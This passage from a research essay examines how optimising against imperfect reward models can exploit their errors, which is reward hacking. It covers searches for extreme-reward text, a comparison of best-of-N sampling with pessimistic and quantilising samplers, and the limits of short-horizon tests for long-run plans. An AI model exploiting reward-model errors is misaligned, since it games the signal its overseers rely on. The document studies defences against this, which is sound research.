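Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats from the model's usual output and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no way to exploit this reward model with a small divergence, although a different search might. It was unclear whether the scores for strings of random tokens had a heavy tail, though an outlier in one of the plots could indicate one.

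Even with heavy tails, the theorem doesn't show that training would find the harmful policy, because other policies can score just as well. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. But they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

### A sampler with capped ratios

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested a rule that does cap the ratios. They first show a weakness of best-of-N sampling, which is that the reward model's error on the chosen answer can grow with N. Let ε be the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. Best-of-N sampling makes each answer at most N times as likely, so the average squared error of the chosen answer is at most N × ε², and its average error is at most √N × ε. With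 ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1, the largest possible error, for N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

A small N also has a drawback, because the few answers the model writes may not include a good one. If ε is small, the best compromise on N leaves a loss proportional to ε^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

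An alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives zero probability to answers that score below a cut-off. It increases the probability of higher-scoring answers in proportion to how far their scores exceed the cut-off. A quantiliser instead increases the probability of every answer above its threshold by the same factor.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is 0.9. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule then multiplies probabilities by a factor that rises from 0 at the cut-off to 20 at the top, and its average score is 0.967. A quantiliser with q = 5 per cent has the same maximum factor and a higher average score, 0.975, as Taylor's theorem implies. But the pessimistic rule has a lower average factor over the answers it picks, 13.3 instead of 20. A quantiliser with an average factor of 13.3 would keep the top 7.5 per cent and score 0.9625 on average, slightly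 less than the pessimistic rule. The quantiliser therefore gives the better guarantee if the designers know the average size of the errors, while the pessimistic rule does if they know the average of the squared errors.

In both rules, a parameter separate from N sets how strongly the rule selects. Drawing more answers only makes the sampling more accurate, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as computing power increases.

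Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-N sampling on questions whose answers are right or wrong. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over ordinary answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 answers per question. The margins of error are about 1 point for school maths and 4 points for harder maths.

| Reward model | School maths, best of N | School maths, pessimism | Harder maths, best of N | Harder maths, pessimism |
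|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic rule clearly helps in one case, where the weakest reward model makes best-of-N sampling worse than no selection. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked its best setting for each case but kept N at 8,192. With the better reward models, choosing the best of thousands of answers greatly improved accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions suit best-of-N sampling, and that the gap between the two methods would be larger in tests that also checked the reasoning behind an answer.

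### How far are these tests from long-run plans?

The language-model tests use single answers that experimenters can score immediately. A wrong answer to a maths question has no further consequences, so these tests don't involve chaos, compounding prediction errors or harm that appears years later.

The tests also cover a small range of selection. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers takes 13 bits of selection, and choosing the best of 60,000 takes about 16. For the planner with 50 decisions, choosing the best of 10^50 plans would take 166. Gao and colleagues' formula correctly predicted results at 10 nats from results at 6, but there is no reason to trust it at the roughly 114 nats that the planner's full search would take.

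Carey's tasks and the grid world involve many steps, but the agents see the result of each action before choosing the next, and the experimenters can start again after a failure. Everitt and colleagues' agent even visits every state, including the corrupt one, before it settles on a choice. It could not do this if some states were disasters, but their proof excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can always leave a state.

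The simplest remedy in these experiments, stopping at the peak, requires someone to measure true value during selection. Another is to collect fresh labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true score by β × d × ln k. At the point where ordinary training peaks, the true score is β × d, so three rounds would roughly double it. They hadn't tested this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. With text, designers can collect new labels in days. If a plan takes 20 years to show its effects, three rounds of labels on real outcomes would take 60 years. Designers could avoid the wait by using a world model to predict the outcomes, but the labels would then contain that model's errors.
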